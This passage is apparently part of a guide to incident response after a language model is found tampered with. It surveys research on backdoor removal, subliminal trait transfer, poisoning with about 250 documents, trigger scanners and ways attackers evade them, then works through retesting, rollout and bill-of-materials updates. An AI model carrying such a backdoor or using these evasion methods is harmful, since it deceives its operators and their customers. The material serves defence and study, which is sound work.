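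Huang and colleagues' own results are more encouraging. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, set up as a tool-using agent. A defender who didn't know the trigger then taught the model a second backdoor, with a known trigger, and trained it to stop responding to that one. Teaching the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56 per cent of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. In other cases the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action.

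After both steps, the original attack worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. This is a good result for a defender who knows so little, but the method has two drawbacks during an incident. The researchers could identify the five failed runs because they knew the original triggers, whereas a team that didn't know the trigger couldn't check whether the method had worked. The team would also have deliberately added another backdoor to its model.

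### When the team knows the trigger

Removing a backdoor works much better once someone has identified the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared five methods on two models with about 4 billion parameters each. The table gives the average attack success rate over six attacks.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
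| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| The same, with the trigger added to each prompt | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW, which keeps neighbouring layers consistent | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The results for clean fine-tuning varied so much between attacks that the average is a poor guide to any one case. CROW looks excellent on Gemma, but it also reduced the model's performance on general tests by almost 15 per cent and raised its rate of harmful responses by nearly 20 percentage points. It largely failed on Qwen.

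NEEDLE edits the weights without further training. It compares the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger, takes the average difference as the direction of the backdoor, and changes the weights so that they no longer write anything in that direction. Deleting the direction without other precautions can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, because the direction overlaps with those the model uses for refusal. In one test, this raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE protects four refusal directions during the edit, which reduced the increase to about 6 points.

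Gradient ascent, a common removal method, can also fail on classifiers. It trains the model not to give the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that this lowers the score of the attacker's category and raises the scores of all the others, so the trigger may produce a different wrong answer. If the firm tried this on C, a misrouted ticket might go to a different wrong queue, and C would still pass a test that checked only for the original mistake.

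Chapagain and colleagues instead train the classifier to give the same answer with and without the trigger. This is a more sensible aim, but they caution that the training does not guarantee this for triggers not used in it.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. So if a clean base is available, retraining from it is nearly always better than trying to clean the compromised model. The firm has M-Feb and doesn't know the trigger in M-Mar, so it has no reason to try to clean M-Mar.

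### What passes through a model's outputs

C's only link to M-Mar is the 50,000 labels it was trained on. Those labels could pass on a hidden behaviour, depending on the kind of behaviour and how the two models are related.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than before, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

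Cloud and colleagues found that the student picked up the teacher's trait when the two shared a starting model, but not when they had started from different ones. Their theoretical explanation is that training a model to imitate another with the same starting weights tends to move its weights in the same direction as the other's, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

In later experiments, Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning varied with adapter size, disappeared under full fine-tuning, and often faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it under full fine-tuning, and between models with different starting weights, training data and designs. Sharing a starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes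 a large difference.

In Tang and colleagues' tests on Pythia, a family of small research models, 97 per cent of students that shared the teacher's starting model showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data both differed, 19 per cent of students exceeded the controls, with a median gain of 0.8 points. One of those students still gained 61 points, so a small median gain doesn't rule out a large one in a particular case.

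Text written by a compromised model can pass on hidden preferences even after filtering. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 write short answers to everyday questions while secretly favouring a person, country or religion. They removed every answer in which a filter could detect the preference, but models from other families, including GPT-4.1, still picked it up when trained on the rest. This happened even after another model had reworded every answer. A team whose training data came from a compromised model therefore has a strong reason to regenerate the data rather than try to clean it.

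Backdoors seem to pass from teacher to student models less easily than general preferences do. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues trained students to imitate backdoored teachers on clean instructions. With six existing kinds of backdoor, the trigger worked on the students less than 6 per cent of the time. These triggers almost never appeared in the training prompts, which is probably why the students didn't learn the teacher's response to them. De Muri and colleagues then built a backdoor whose trigger combined several common words, and it worked on the students in up to about 60 per cent of attempts. Those students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, which carries much more information than a single answer.

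Most of this is reassuring about C. It has a different structure from M, didn't start from the same weights, and received only a queue name for each ticket. A hidden preference for cats or a particular company would have had very little opportunity to transfer. However, all these studies were of models that generate text, so applying their findings to a ticket classifier is a matter of judgement.

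But C could still have learned wrong labels directly if any of the 50,000 tickets contained the trigger. The doctored chat templates that malspark found reacted to a very common phrase, so the firm can't assume that M's trigger is rare. So it discards the labels and retrains C.

### Why deleting poisoned records is not enough

Training uses each record to adjust the model's weights slightly, and the finished model doesn't consult the dataset again, so deleting a bad record afterwards affects only models trained later. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) notes that retraining from scratch without the record removes its influence entirely but takes a lot of computing. A team that saved a copy of the model partway through training, before it reached the bad records, can restart from that copy. If a system looks up documents each time it answers a question, deleting a bad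 document does take effect once the team has also cleared any search index and cache.

Retraining helps only if the team has found nearly all the poisoned records. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, presents evidence that surprisingly few are needed to compromise a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

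One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones they needed.

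These results don't show that fewer than 250 poisoned documents would be safe. The attacks produced simple behaviours, the largest model was small by current standards, and the study didn't test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of these backdoors. Other attacks may also work differently. In *Phantom Transfer*, success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, not their number.

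Still, this result means a team should judge a clean-up by how many poisoned documents remain rather than by the share it removed. If an attacker added 1,000 documents and the team finds 75 per cent of them, 250 remain, which was enough in these experiments. *Potion* (2024) tested image classifiers in cases where defenders had found anything from a single poisoned image to all of them. Overall, full retraining removed only about 41 per cent of the poison's effect, because the new model learned the backdoor from the images that had not been found. It is usually safer to go back to a snapshot from before the poisoning and add later records only after checking where they came from.

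### Keeping a suspect model when there is no replacement

Sometimes a team has no clean version and no adequate substitute. For example, a charity might find a backdoor in the model it uses to translate medical leaflets into a language that no other available model handles well. Switching the model off would certainly harm the people who need the leaflets, while the backdoor might never activate. The charity could instead let only its own staff enter text, remove the model's access to tools, and have a fluent speaker check every translation against the original.

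The objection is that nobody can measure how much these restrictions help when the trigger is unknown. In Luong and Chen's results for input filters, ONION, which removes words that look out of place, cut the success rate of the rare-string trigger to 21 per cent on film reviews with BERT, but the ordinary-sentence trigger still worked 94 per cent of the time. A team that had tested the filter only against strange words would have thought it was fairly well protected.

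The charity's plan is reasonable because a fluent reader can catch a bad translation before it reaches a patient, whatever caused the error. That reasoning is much weaker for a model that acts on its own or reads text from strangers, since any of those strangers could supply the trigger. The team should avoid training other models on the suspect model's outputs, and should set a date to replace the suspect model or switch it off.

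### The firm's schedule

On the evening of 13 March, with M-Feb in place, the firm makes a decision about each artifact.

The firm keeps A2, whose weights are clean, and retrains A1. The old A1 would load on M-Feb and might be harmless there, since most of any backdoor would be in M-Mar's weights. But nobody has tested that, and retraining takes only an evening. Before retraining, an engineer checks that A1's training examples are summaries that staff wrote in January. If M-Mar had written them, the firm would have needed new examples too.

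The firm also has to rebuild Q from M-Feb and the new A1. Some backdoors appear only after quantisation, so the new Q will need its own tests.

For C, the firm keeps the 50,000 tickets but has M-Feb relabel them. At an assumed half second per label, this takes just under seven hours. Staff working at 20 seconds per ticket would need about 280 hours. An engineer runs the first 500 tickets as a trial, which takes about four minutes, and reads a sample of the labels before starting the rest.

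The firm also keeps the old labels for comparison. If M-Feb and M-Mar consistently disagree about one kind of ticket, that could be the first clue to what the attacker changed. The models may also agree only because the trigger didn't appear in these tickets.

The other times in this schedule are also assumptions. The firm uses two machines, one for each chain of tasks.

| Task | What it needs first | Time | Start | Finish |
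|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel the tickets | M-Feb | 7 hours | 18:00 | 01:00 |
| Retrain C | The new labels | 1 hour | 01:00 | 02:00 |
| Retrain A1 | M-Feb | 4 hours | 18:00 | 22:00 |
| Rebuild Q | M-Feb and the new A1 | 1 hour | 22:00 | 23:00 |

The work totals 13 hours, but the two chains run side by side, so everything is ready after eight hours. Adding a machine for A1 wouldn't make the firm finish any sooner, because the relabelling takes longest. If the firm split the labels between two machines instead, C would be ready at 22:30 and Q would finish last, at 23:00.

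If the firm has only one machine, it should retrain A1 and rebuild Q first. They would still be ready by 23:00, and C would follow at 07:00. Starting with the labels would delay A1 and Q by eight hours without shortening the whole job.

The firm has to wait for the new A1 before building Q, because building it sooner would put the suspect adapter back on six customers' computers. It also can't return anything to service just because each part now comes from a clean source. Li and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, so the new A1 could have faults the attacker didn't cause.

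## Retesting the features before they return to service

By 02:00 on 14 March, the firm has a new summary adapter (A1), a new quantised build (Q) and a new ticket classifier (C). Summaries, reply drafts and routing are still off. Before turning any of them back on, the firm must check whether the feature still works, whether the compromise is gone, and whether the replacement parts have introduced new faults.

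### Why good scores say little about the compromise

| Question | Main evidence | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature still do its job? | The same cases run through the old and new builds | Anything the cases don't contain, including a trigger |
| Is the compromise gone? | Records of where each part came from, plus scans | Tampering older than the records, and backdoors the scanner can't find |
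| Are there new faults? | Awkward and hostile inputs, and lists of known flaws | Faults that nobody thought to test for |

A backdoored model works normally until its trigger appears, so it should score well on the quality tests most teams already have. Good scores on those tests are therefore not enough to justify switching the feature back on.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turned a small model into a filter for prompt injections, which are inputs that try to smuggle instructions into an AI system. A clean adapter and a backdoored one each classified 95.7 per cent of ordinary test prompts correctly, but the backdoored one classified every injection in the test as harmless when the trigger preceded it.

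The same holds for general benchmarks. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5 per cent of that of matching clean models. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, changed by up to 10 per cent for some attacks, but they rose for some kinds of backdoor and fell for others. A team without a matching clean model wouldn't know what score to expect.

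Retraining can introduce new faults even when every part is clean, so the firm tests for them separately by running 200 awkward tickets through each feature. Some contain instructions aimed at the model or ask for another customer's data. Others are abusive, almost empty, very long or in a language the firm rarely sees.

### Comparing summaries case by case

The firm tests summaries on 400 tickets from December that it did not use to train A1. A summary passes if it includes every fact that staff have listed for that ticket and adds nothing false. An engineer runs the old build (M-Mar with the old A1) on an isolated computer, and four people mark the 800 summaries from the two builds without knowing which build produced each one. At a minute per summary, the marking takes a little over three hours.

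The old build passes 368 tickets and the new one passes 352.

| | New build passes | New build fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old build passes** | 344 | 24 |
| **Old build fails** | 8 | 24 |

The pass rate has fallen from 92 to 88 per cent. Both builds summarised the same tickets, so a paired test makes better use of the data than a test that treats the results as two separate samples. The separate-samples test would give a p-value of about 0.06, which might lead someone to put the drop down to chance.

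McNemar's test looks only at the tickets where the result changed. There are 32 of these, 24 lost and 8 gained. If the builds were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,8)] / 2³² ≈ 0.007

where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k tickets out of 32. So the drop is very unlikely to be chance.

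The p-value doesn't show whether the drop matters. With 40,000 tickets and the same share of changed results, a drop of 0.3 points would also be statistically significant, though few customers would notice it. Before seeing any results, the team should decide how large a drop it can accept, because anyone who sets the limit afterwards will be tempted to choose one that the new build meets.

The firm's product owner set the limit on 13 March at 3 percentage points. The firm's customers handle about 4,000 tickets a day, so the limit would allow up to 120 more poor summaries a day. Customers' staff could catch most of these because the full ticket is on the same screen. The owner also ruled out any new failure in which a summary omits a safety risk or a legal deadline, regardless of the average result. A feature that blocks abuse without human review would need a much tighter limit.

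To meet the limit, the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss has to be below 3 points. The interval is

(24 − 8)/400 ± 1.96 × √(24 + 8 − (24 − 8)²/400) / 400

which runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points, so the new build fails.

This rule is hard to meet with only 400 tickets. A comparison of two equally good builds that disagreed on 8 per cent of tickets would pass only a little over half the time, and the firm would need about 700 tickets to raise that to 80 per cent. A failure is therefore a reason to look at the lost cases before rejecting the build.

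An engineer reads all 24 and finds that in 15 of them the summary leaves out the end of a long ticket. On 7 March a colleague had cut the reminder to read the whole conversation from the prompt, because M-Mar didn't need it. M-Feb does need it, so the engineer restores the February wording.

Testing the new prompt on the same 400 tickets would overstate its performance, because the engineer chose it to fix failures on those tickets. The firm prepares another 400 from November. The old build passes 366 of them and the new one passes 364. The new build fails 12 that the old one passed, and passes 10 that the old one failed. The interval for the change in pass rate now runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.8, which is within the limit. None of the 12 new failures involves a safety risk or a deadline.

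### When the old scores came from a compromised model

The old build is an odd standard because it contains the tampered weights. The tampering may have made its summaries worse, in which case matching them proves little, and even if the build scored well, nobody can be sure why. Its score still shows what customers had become used to, but the firm also needs a more trustworthy baseline.

The best comparison is usually with the last version the team has reason to trust, run again on the same cases. Before A1 existed, the firm produced summaries with M-Feb and a written prompt. That version passes 335 of the December tickets, so even the first attempt at a new build, which passed 352, was better. If no such version survives, the team can have staff do the task on a sample of cases and compare the new build's results with theirs, or set a minimum pass rate.

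The correct answers must also come from a source that the compromised model didn't influence. NCSC-NZ warns that a comparison is invalid if its reference data is compromised too. If the firm had used M-Mar's summaries as reference answers, the new build would have lost marks wherever it differed from the tampered model. The same problem would have arisen if M-Mar had done the marking. The firm's lists of facts come from staff, and the December file still matches a backup from January.

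### What 3,000 clean answers can prove

The firm also sends 3,000 random prompts to the new build and finds no harmful or bizarre answers. If the true failure rate on such prompts were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below that. When a test finds no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts.

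This is good evidence against ordinary faults, which turn up at random. It is very weak evidence against a backdoor. If the trigger appeared in one prompt per million, the chance of meeting it at least once in the sample would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent

The firm would need about three million random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger, and someone would still have to recognise the bad answer. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in a ticket, so an attack could work every time even if the failure rate on random prompts were tiny.

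Suppose an engineer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a model contained a backdoor with such a trigger. After 3,000 clean answers, the engineer should still put the chance at 49.9 per cent.

The February backup and the publisher's login records, which show where M-Feb came from, are far stronger evidence than the retest. M-Feb could contain this attacker's backdoor only if the attacker had access weeks earlier and left no trace. The firm should therefore base its claim that the compromise is gone mainly on the backup and login records.

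Provenance can't rule out that the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data, so it is worth asking whether a scanner could.

### What backdoor detectors can find

Lelle tested two ways of checking an adapter without knowing its trigger. The behavioural check puts about 20 candidate phrases, one at a time, in front of known injections and measures how often the adapter classifies the injections as harmless. It flags the adapter if this rate is much higher for one phrase than for the rest, or if the average rate is too high. The weight-level check measures how strongly the adapter changes each part of the base model, without running the model, and flags adapters whose changes are unusually uneven.

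On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, both checks caught all 30 backdoored adapters, as long as the behavioural check included phrases similar to the trigger. Without such phrases, the behavioural check caught 25 or 26, depending on the measure. The ones it missed had backdoors that didn't work reliably.

The weight-level check was unreliable on the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. The best of the 19 measures Lelle tried caught only nine of 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one. At this size, the random numbers that training starts from affected the weights more than the poisoning did. The behavioural check, with its original threshold, caught all six backdoored adapters in a smaller test on the same model and all three on a model from another family.

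Neither check raised a false alarm on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but this was guaranteed because Lelle set each threshold just high enough to pass all four of the clean adapters available. Even if Lelle had chosen the thresholds in advance, no false alarms in four tries would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 53 per cent.

Choosing the candidate phrases is harder. The trigger in the main experiments cited a particular internet standard. One model learned to react to almost any citation of that kind, while another reacted mostly to the first word, "per". When the trigger was made of everyday words instead, one of the two behavioural measures failed completely unless the candidate phrases overlapped with the trigger. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't tell how good its list of phrases is.

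#### Scanning whole models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a way to get some candidate trigger phrases from the model itself. They observed that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often include pieces of those examples. It then looks for recurring text and tests whether adding it to ordinary questions sharply changes the answers.

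The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed reply, and five of six whose trigger made them write insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is stronger evidence than a test on only four but is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21 per cent.

Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly assume that the trigger is a fixed phrase and that the attacker hasn't tried to evade the scanner. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and should be part of a wider defence.

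The model may also leak no examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Their method trains a clean public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to set off the backdoor, the copy doesn't learn it. The two models then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

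Comparing the two models can uncover triggers that depend on meaning instead of exact words. One of the test models had a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. The ranking scored 0.78 out of 1 for placing the relevant groups near the top, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with a fixed marker as its trigger, the ranking scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

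The method produces a list for someone to read, and it can only identify prompts that are in the test set. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption seems fair when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is an obscure string of characters.

A team that knows which bad behaviour it fears can try many possible triggers and see which ones cause it. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random words and word fragments plus the real trigger, which ranked first in 14 of 28 settings. A team in an incident would find this harder, because it would have to get the trigger onto the list without knowing it. Some models also reacted to almost anything. In one, 97 per cent of the random candidates changed a safety label. Three methods for working out the trigger from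 the model's gradients never found it.

A team that has only API access could try *self-feeding*, where each answer becomes the next prompt. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), the method exposed backdoors in five of six models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Repeating the same ordinary prompt succeeded in only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model. Self-feeding from any single starting prompt had a detection rate of only 19.2 per cent, so a team would need to try several. It would also need a way to recognise malicious output.

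#### False alarms and attackers who know the method

A scanner that catches most backdoors may still be of little use if it also flags every clean model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly labelled four of five tampered models as "backdoored". It rated the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A team using that scanner could act on a "backdoored" verdict but would learn almost nothing from a "suspicious" one.

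Most of these results also come from attackers who didn't try to evade detection. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested a detection method against attackers who did. The method compares a model's weights with those of its clean base and picks out the word most likely to belong to the trigger. On two small models, it named part of the real trigger in all 14 cases without evasion. It also withstood some attempts at evasion. For example, it succeeded on 12 of 14 models whose attacker had avoided changing the layers it reads. But two other kinds of evasion defeated it every time, and both could do so without weakening the backdoor.

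Khilar also cites mathematical proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the weights would reveal. These proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly, so they may not apply to someone who can only add bad examples to the training data. But M's attacker replaced the weights and could have produced the new ones by any method.

The firm has an unusual chance to test a scanner on a model it knows someone tampered with. It scans the sealed copy of M-Mar before scanning anything else, and the scanner finds nothing. The attacker may have changed M in some way other than adding a backdoor, or the scanner may have missed a backdoor. Either way, the scanner can't detect what this attacker did, so a clean result for M-Feb wouldn't rule out the same tampering. If the scanner had found a trigger, the firm could have tried it on every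 rebuilt feature, which would have been a much better test than random prompts.

Comparing the two sets of labels for C doesn't reveal the trigger either. The labels from M-Feb and M-Mar differ on 1,100 of the 50,000 tickets, but the differences follow no obvious pattern.

### Testing the build that ships

These test results apply only to the build tested. For a model, the build includes the base weights, the adapter, the chat template, the precision, the system prompt, the sampling settings, any filters and the tools the model can use. Changing any of these after testing creates a different build.

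An engineer can easily test the wrong thing, for example by loading the base model in a notebook with a template from another source instead of the one customers will use. The models that malspark found, whose doctored templates told agents to run a script, would have passed that test. A test can also miss a problem if the agent has no command line, because an input that would make it run a program in production may produce only an odd sentence. The team should give the model the same tools as in production, but connect them to dummy accounts on an isolated machine.

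*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) confirms that some backdoors appear only after quantisation, so tests of a full-precision model can't clear its 4-bit build. The firm therefore tests Q separately, using the same software and type of hardware as the six customers who run it. Q passes 361 of the November tickets, three fewer than the full-precision build. The firm also reruns the 200 awkward tickets.

The firm hashes every file before the tests and has its release system reject anything that doesn't match, so that it releases only the build it tested. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. A list of approved hashes is enough for a small firm, provided the person who built a version can't also approve it.

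### Prompts, thresholds and search indexes

Replacing a model can break parts of a feature that nobody tampered with, because people adjusted those parts to suit the old model. The shortened summary prompt was an example. Code that reads the model's answers may also fail if their format changes, and a length limit that suited the old model may cut off the new one's answers.

Confidence thresholds need particular attention because two classifiers can report the same confidence and be right at quite different rates. The firm's routing service sends a ticket straight to a queue if C is at least 80 per cent confident and otherwise asks a person. The firm tests the new C on 1,000 tickets that staff routed in January, since testing it on labels from M-Feb would only show that it had learned to copy M-Feb.

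| Threshold | Tickets routed automatically | Sent to the wrong queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 780 | 16 (2.1%) |
| 70% | 890 | 26 (2.9%) |

The old C routed about 900 tickets in every 1,000 automatically. If the firm kept the threshold at 80 per cent, its customers' staff would have to sort roughly twice as many by hand. The firm's limit for wrong queues is 3 per cent, so it lowers the threshold to 70 per cent. It will check the new threshold on new tickets during the release, because it used these 1,000 tickets to choose it.

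Search also depends on an index, which stores the list of numbers that the embedding model produced for each document. The software compares each query with those lists. Numbers from different embedding models aren't comparable, even if the lists are the same length, so a team that replaces the model but keeps the index may get poor results without any error message.

The firm's embedding model, E, is unaffected, so its index can stay. If the firm had needed to replace E, it would have had to embed every stored ticket again, which would take just under three hours for 2 million tickets at 200 a second. The safest way to do this is to build the new index alongside the old one, add any tickets that arrive in the meantime, and switch the model and index together. The firm would also need to reset any similarity cut-off for search results.

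### Returning to service in stages

The firm begins with a few customers because live use will include cases that its tests didn't. Reply drafts go first, once they pass their own tests, because a person reads each one before sending it and the firm ran the same base model and adapter in February. Summaries and routing follow on 17 March. The six customers with Q have their own schedule, which leaves 34 on the firm's servers.

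How long each stage should last depends on how rare a fault the firm wants to catch. The last column uses the same approximation as for the 3,000 prompts.

| Stage | Customers | Tickets per day | Days | Total so far | Fault with a 95% chance of having appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 17 March | 2 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 1 in 130 |
| From 19 March | 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,400 | 1 in 1,100 |
| From 22 March | 34 | 3,400 | 14 | 51,000 | 1 in 17,000 |

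The firm asks the first two customers to check every summary against its ticket, because a fault could appear without anyone noticing it. After that it relies mostly on monitoring. It tracks how often staff rewrite a draft, how often they move a ticket to another queue, how long the summaries are, and whether any output contains a link or command that wasn't in the ticket. According to NCSC-NZ, unusual outputs can be a sign of a backdoor, but the data used for comparison must itself be sound. The firm therefore compares the new figures with February's and leaves out 5 to 12 March, when M-Mar was running.

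It also decides in advance what will stop the release. One unexplained link or command switches the feature off at once. If staff move more than 5 per cent of automatically routed tickets in a day, routing returns to the previous stage. These rules would catch an obvious fault but could miss a backdoor that leaves one fact out of a summary.

#### What rolling back can and cannot undo

Many release systems automatically restore the previous build when something goes wrong, but after a compromise that build may be the compromised one. The firm therefore deletes every build containing M-Mar or the old A1, Q or C from its release system. If summaries fail, the firm goes back to M-Feb with the February prompt. If routing fails, people sort the tickets by hand.

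Rolling back affects only what the system does next. It can't recall an email, return a misrouted ticket that someone has already closed, or remove an output that another team has used as training data. The compromised build's summaries are still attached to customers' tickets, so the firm has to regenerate them. The firm can't roll back Q without the help of the customers who run it.

A rollback may also fail if other parts have changed. For instance, if the firm had replaced E, it could return to the old embedding model only by restoring the old index and adding the tickets that had arrived since.

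### Deciding when the incident is over

Without written criteria, an incident tends to end when people get tired of it. The firm wrote its criteria on 13 March, and someone who didn't work on the repairs has to confirm that it has met them all:

- Every feature on the list has a verdict of affected or not affected. Any that is still unknown, such as the sales demonstration, stays off and has a named owner.
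- The firm has replaced every credential that was on the four model hosts.
- Every running model matches the hash of a tested build, and no copy of M-Mar remains outside the sealed evidence.
- Each feature has passed its tests within the limits set beforehand.
- All six customers with Q have installed the new build and sent back its hash.
- The firm has replaced the summaries that the compromised build wrote.
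- All 34 hosted customers have used the features for 14 days without an unexplained alert.
- The bill of materials is correct, and everyone who needed to know has heard from the firm.

The earliest possible closing date is 5 April. If one criterion can't be met, perhaps because a customer won't install the new Q, a named manager can accept the remaining risk in writing, but the firm shouldn't quietly drop the criterion.

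None of the criteria requires proof that M-Feb has no backdoor, because no test available to the firm could provide it. The firm will instead reopen the incident if it learns of M's trigger, finds evidence that the intruder had access before 2 March, or matches a tampered file to one of its own. It also plans to rerun the tests every month and whenever a better scanner appears. NCSC-NZ advises testing throughout a model's life, since both the model and the testing methods can change.

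## Updating the bill of materials

By 16 March the firm has tested builds that it can release, but its SBOMs still describe the builds it switched off. It needs correct records of both, because six customers will keep running the old Q until they install the new one.

### A new bill for the new build, a revision for the old one

Under the Frequency practice in CISA's 2026 baseline, every new build or release should get its own SBOM, even if the only change is an updated component. If an SBOM's author learns something new about the components of an existing build, or finds an error in its SBOM, the author should issue a revised one. Under a second practice, Accommodation of Updates, authors should correct errors promptly and recipients should be ready to accept corrections.

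The 2021 edition called the second practice "Accommodation of Mistakes". CISA changed it because tools have improved enough for recipients to expect accurate data. Recipients may also take errors into account when they assess a supplier's risk. That might tempt a supplier to leave an embarrassing bill uncorrected, but a customer who finds the error later will have less reason to trust the supplier's other bills.

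The firm therefore asks whether a build has changed or only what it knows about that build.

| Product | Bill for the old build | Bill for the new build |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket summaries | Revised: M-Mar was tampered with, and A1 came from it | New: M-Feb and the retrained A1 |
| Q | Revised for the same reason | New: built from M-Feb and the retrained A1 |
| Reply drafts | Revised: M-Mar was tampered with | New: M-Feb and the same A2 |
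| Ticket routing | Revised: M-Mar wrote C's training labels | New: C retrained on labels from M-Feb |
| Search | Unchanged | New, because the firm rebuilt the machines |

The firm keeps the old bills even after every customer has upgraded. If someone identifies M's trigger in June, the firm will need to know which builds contained M-Mar and who had them. CISA suggests that suppliers can publish each SBOM at a version-specific web address, which would keep both old and new bills available.

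### The fields that matter after a compromise

The general baseline has grown from seven data fields in 2021 to 17, but none of the new fields are specific to AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for AI in May 2026, which suppliers should use in addition to the general fields. The group sorts these elements into seven clusters, but only a few matter much after a compromise.

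| Element | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Every identifier the model has, such as its package address and full commit |
| Model version | The exact version, in place of a branch name such as "main" |
| Model hash | A hash of the weights that the team computed from its own copy |
| Model lineage | The parent model, any model whose outputs it learned from, and known descendants |
| Dataset hash | A hash of the exact file used for training |
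| Dataset provenance | Where the data came from and how someone collected, cleaned and labelled it |
| Dataset dependency relationship | The software used to make or label the dataset, and any dataset it came from |
| Vulnerability referencing | A link to the place where the supplier posts known flaws |
| The bill's version, timestamp and signature | Which revision this is, when the author last changed it, and who signed it |

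The dataset fields are essential for C, the ticket classifier. The firm trained the old and new versions of C on the same 50,000 tickets, so a bill that gave only the dataset's name would be the same for both. The dataset's hash changes because the labels changed, and the provenance field can show whether M-Mar or M-Feb produced them.

The G7 text puts model lineage under "model description", together with the model's abilities and limitations, rather than in its own field. One supplier might give the parent's exact commit there, while another writes a sentence that no tool can search reliably. A separate element for dependencies can also record that one component is largely derived from another. CISA's version of that element is narrower and covers components that another component needs to operate. C runs without M, so a bill that follows only the general baseline could leave out the connection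 between them.

The vulnerability link is useful because the supplier can update the linked page without reissuing the bill of materials. The supplier can then report in a separate VEX statement whether the vulnerability affects a product.

A signature shows who signed the bill and that nobody has altered it since, but the contents may still be wrong. If the signing key was on a machine that ran an attacker's code, the team has to replace the key before signing anything else. Customers will then need the new public key to check the revised bills.

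In an incident, the Models and Datasets clusters matter most. Metadata, which describes the bill itself, comes close behind because recipients need it to tell a revised bill from the original. The G7 group instead describes all the clusters apart from Metadata as equally important, which may be reasonable for buying or auditing an AI system.

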